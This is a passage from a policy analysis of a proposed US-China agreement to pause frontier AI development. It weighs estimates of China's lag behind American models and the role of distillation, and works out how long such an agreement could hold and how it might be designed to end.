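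Analysts disagree about how much access to American models has helped China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. That estimate builds on calculations by IFP, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, but IFP thinks distillation lets the Chinese companies close half of that gap. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main source of Chinese progress.

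If the sceptical view is right, access is safer to offer, but an agreement would hold for less time because a capable follower needs little help to catch up. Gan's agreement would last only 2.5 months if diffusion supplied 41 per cent of the follower's progress instead of 81 and the follower's own research made up the difference.

The leader can also limit what the follower learns. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic thinks its measures against distillation, such as hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data collected this way by 90 to 99 per cent. But resellers still offer access through foreign accounts. A customer who uses a model to write software can also see the actions it takes and test the code, and those actions and test results are enough to train another model.

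### How far behind the follower is

The six-month lag in Gan's example comes from the AI Futures Project, which suggested a range of four to eight months. By the end of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by less than that. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier.

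Other estimates are somewhat longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

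These figures compare AI models by public release date, which doesn't quite give the lag used in Gan's model. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for that reason. So six months is still a reasonable guess, but three is plausible enough to test.

Gan doesn't work through a three-month lag, but the result can be calculated from the paper's equations. With the other inputs unchanged, the follower would be about nine months from catching up when the pause began, and the agreement would fail at about month 8. That estimate is probably too long, because a follower with those inputs would have been falling further behind before the pause. If it had instead been keeping pace three months behind, with diffusion still supplying 81 per cent of its progress, it would be about six months from catching up, and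 the agreement could never start at the original cost of monitoring.

If access didn't speed catch-up, a believable promise of access would matter more than in Gan's original example. A half-believed promise would let the agreement start and hold for about six months, and a fully believed one would let it hold for about 17 months.

An agreement whose lifespan is so uncertain needs a planned way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely resuming development. It also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Gan's results suggest keeping the first period well under 19 months, and under eight months if the follower is only three months behind. The two governments could then renew the agreement if inspections had become cheaper or the promised access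 had arrived.
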